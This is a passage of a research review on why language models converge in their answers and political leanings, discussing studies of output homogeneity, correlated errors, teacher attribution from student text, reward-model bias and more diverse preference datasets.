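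Jiang and colleagues named shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes, but did not test either. Their choice of requests may also have increased the similarity. The requests came from people's conversations with GPT-4 in WildChat, which also includes GPT-4's replies, so a model trained on WildChat could have learned GPT-4's answer to a request used in the test.

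In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, which have almost nothing in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

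They also disputed the best-known example, in which requests for a metaphor about time seemed to produce two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a set of the original answers, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the models had converged on one idea, with many rare alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

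One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh scored each answer $a$ by how surprising it was, given the answers of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

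Here $n_a$ is how often the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of different answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2. Models from the leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese labs' models averaged 1.59, so the two groups were about equally conventional.

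The census also compares models with people, which *Artificial Hivemind* did not. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the models' favourite answers well. Their favourite was also the answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th by that measure among the 122 words they chose.

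If OpenAI's answers were the main cause of this sameness, the models most closely connected with them should give especially typical answers. WizardLM-2 and Hermes 4 were among the least typical, at 3.04 and 3.68 bits, although early models in both series learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because later models in a series can have quite different training data. The least typical models also gave more common answers when Parikh made them always give their most probable answer.

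### What SFT adds to the base model

Parikh compared stages of training in three open projects and found that SFT moved models furthest towards the common answers. One would expect this if models learned those answers from synthetic data. But SFT is also the stage where a base model first learns to answer requests, so it might only reveal favourites the model already had.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to tell these two possibilities apart. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the metaphors used the test topics or the images that models usually choose for them. The fine-tuned model still had clear favourite images for four of the five test topics, such as a river for time, so it did not need SFT to supply them.

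The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When this was the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn food metaphors such as "Time is a sandwich" from one example, but it learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their result with repeated examples is a reason to doubt that SFT cannot introduce it. A teacher model whose answers on immigration always take the same side could easily contribute more than seven such examples to a dataset of 52,000, although they would make up a smaller share of the data than the repeated metaphors did. A student model might also adopt a familiar political position more easily than a strange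 metaphor.

ChatGPT influenced the base model too, because Meta collected Llama 3.1's pretraining text after people had begun posting ChatGPT's answers online. Researchers could test whether models would converge without any synthetic text by repeating the experiment with a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release.

### Shared mistakes

When two students give the same wrong answer in an exam, it is a better sign of copying than the same correct answer, which both may have learned by studying. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

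| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Random choice is too low a standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same tempting option, and the rest divide equally between the other two. Two such models that have never shared any data would agree with probability

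$$0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 0.59$$

which is almost exactly the figure for HELM.

Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with other factors held equal, agreement on errors was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. This could be because they share synthetic data, or because the questions that good models still miss are misleading or have faulty answer keys. Kim and colleagues had no data on the models' teachers to include in the calculation.

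*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It measured each error as $p - o$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Since $o$ is the same for all three models, it makes their errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen and the forecasts are independent of one another and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is

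$$\frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(o)+\text{Var}(p)} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.0625} = 0.8$$

The reported correlations are therefore not good evidence that the three models had anything in common. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied opinions rather than errors, by having 37 models answer questionnaires as imaginary people. Models from the same company agreed with each other only slightly more than models from different companies did.

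### Identifying a teacher from its student's text

Researchers could group released models by teacher if they could identify the teachers from the models' writing. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on answers from five open teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, two Mistral models and Google's Gemma 2. The tasks included summaries, reasoning questions and 10,000 requests from Alpaca.

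Sentence structure was better for matching students to teachers than similarity of wording or the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text, which were both almost useless. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a small red car" becomes determiner, adjective, adjective, noun. They trained a simple classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' writing, then applied it to the students' writing. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. On the Alpaca requests, it was right 55% of the time, and short sequences of actual words did about as well.

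The method would be harder to use on released models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that the classifier has no "none of these" option, so it names a teacher even for a model that had none. The paper proposes another method, SCOUT, for students that were trained further after learning from the teacher.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself to find which teacher best explains the change. This removes much of the base model's influence. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual text characters more often than other models, which could help to identify models trained on their outputs. But the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. If GPT-4's answers helped to train Qwen and Qwen's answers trained a new model, both could reasonably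 be called the new model's teacher.

These methods detect a teacher's style, which students can pick up without adopting the teacher's opinions. Researchers studying values would mainly use them to sort models by teacher before measuring the models' positions separately.

### Web text and base models

Pretraining text is a strong rival explanation for a shared lean because every developer uses a great deal of it, much of it from the same websites. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation between political positions in training data and in models, and it was already present in most base models. Political text also made up 1.7 to 2.7 times as large a share of pretraining collections as of post-training datasets. But the correlation doesn't show that pretraining text caused the positions, and newer pretraining collections include some chatbot answers.

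The base model's own leanings better explain differences. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference data, the gap between the two models' scores for words about achievement and relationships narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

More data helped, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the binarized version of UltraFeedback has only about 61,000. Even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the others, and two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly. Two open models may therefore resemble each other because both were built on Llama, even if their developers used different teachers. When the base models differ, these leanings make convergence less likely.

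### Training for truthfulness

Developers also try to make models truthful, which may itself affect the models' political leanings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using 12 combinations of four datasets and three sizes of Pythia. They removed the few political examples they found in the datasets, then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations.

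This result separates the explanations better than most. Pythia's pretraining text dates from before ChatGPT, and people wrote three of the four truthfulness datasets. At least eight of the nine combinations that used those three datasets leaned left, so a left lean can appear without any frontier model's answers in training. Only the fourth dataset, of simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, could have passed on a teacher model's preferences through neutral material. Liu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they trained student models on ordinary test answers.

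However, GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and if it made the left-leaning ones sound more factual, any reward model trained to recognize facts might prefer them. Fulay and colleagues tested whether simple patterns of wording could explain the result. They found such a pattern for the dataset of generated facts but not for the other three, and they left the cause open. The left lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements. Training for truth could plausibly affect the lean on climate, which is partly a question of fact, but that explanation is less convincing for unions.

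### Similar annotators

Companies might also produce similar models because they hire similar people. Fulay and colleagues tested three existing reward models, and all three preferred left-leaning statements. They describe all three as trained on human preferences, but one of them, UltraRM, had also learned from GPT-4's ratings. Another had learned from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which people labelled, so a reward model can lean left without GPT-4's ratings. UltraRM leaned furthest left, but it was also the largest of the three, and larger Pythia models usually leaned further left too.

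Human-labelled datasets can depend on very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made all of HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons. If other companies recruit from the same places and give similar instructions, their models could develop similar values without sharing any data. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared the annotators' politics with those of the resulting models.

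### More varied people and more varied answers

If narrow groups of annotators are part of the problem, asking a wider range of people might help. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched samples in Britain and the United States to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and balanced recruitment elsewhere across world regions. All participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

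Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings are linked to a profile of the participant, so researchers can compare the preferences of different groups instead of training on the average.

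Zhang and colleagues at Meta found that varied annotators aren't enough if the answers they choose between are too similar. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between answers that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone grieving. The choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests, and nearly all the English answers expressed secular values and emphasized personal freedom. The values in those answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

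A preference dataset made in the usual way offers people several answers sampled independently from such models. In sets of four, only 15% included an answer with traditional values. If each answer has the same probability $p$ of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15, \qquad p \approx 0.04$$

At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per request to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking one model to write them together and have them represent "diverse values".

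They then tested what models could learn from independently sampled answers and from deliberately varied ones. For each of PRISM's requests, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. They used these choices to train two Llama models with SFT, DPO and GRPO. Models trained on independently sampled answers beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, as would be expected if they had learned nothing. This happened even with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

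The same judge chose the training answers and evaluated the results, so the win rates may overstate how much the models' values changed. But every condition used the same judge, so the large difference between conditions must come mainly from the answers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that training on preference pairs changes a model's values little when both answers take the same side. Replacing GPT-4's labels with human ones may therefore make little difference if the answers in the dataset all express much the same view of immigration.

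Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 requests, so the dataset records where they disagreed. The training experiments used GPT-4o's choices on PRISM's requests, so they don't show what a model would learn from the choices people made in Community Alignment. A language model wrote all the answers in the new dataset, so people could prefer only views that appeared in its answers.
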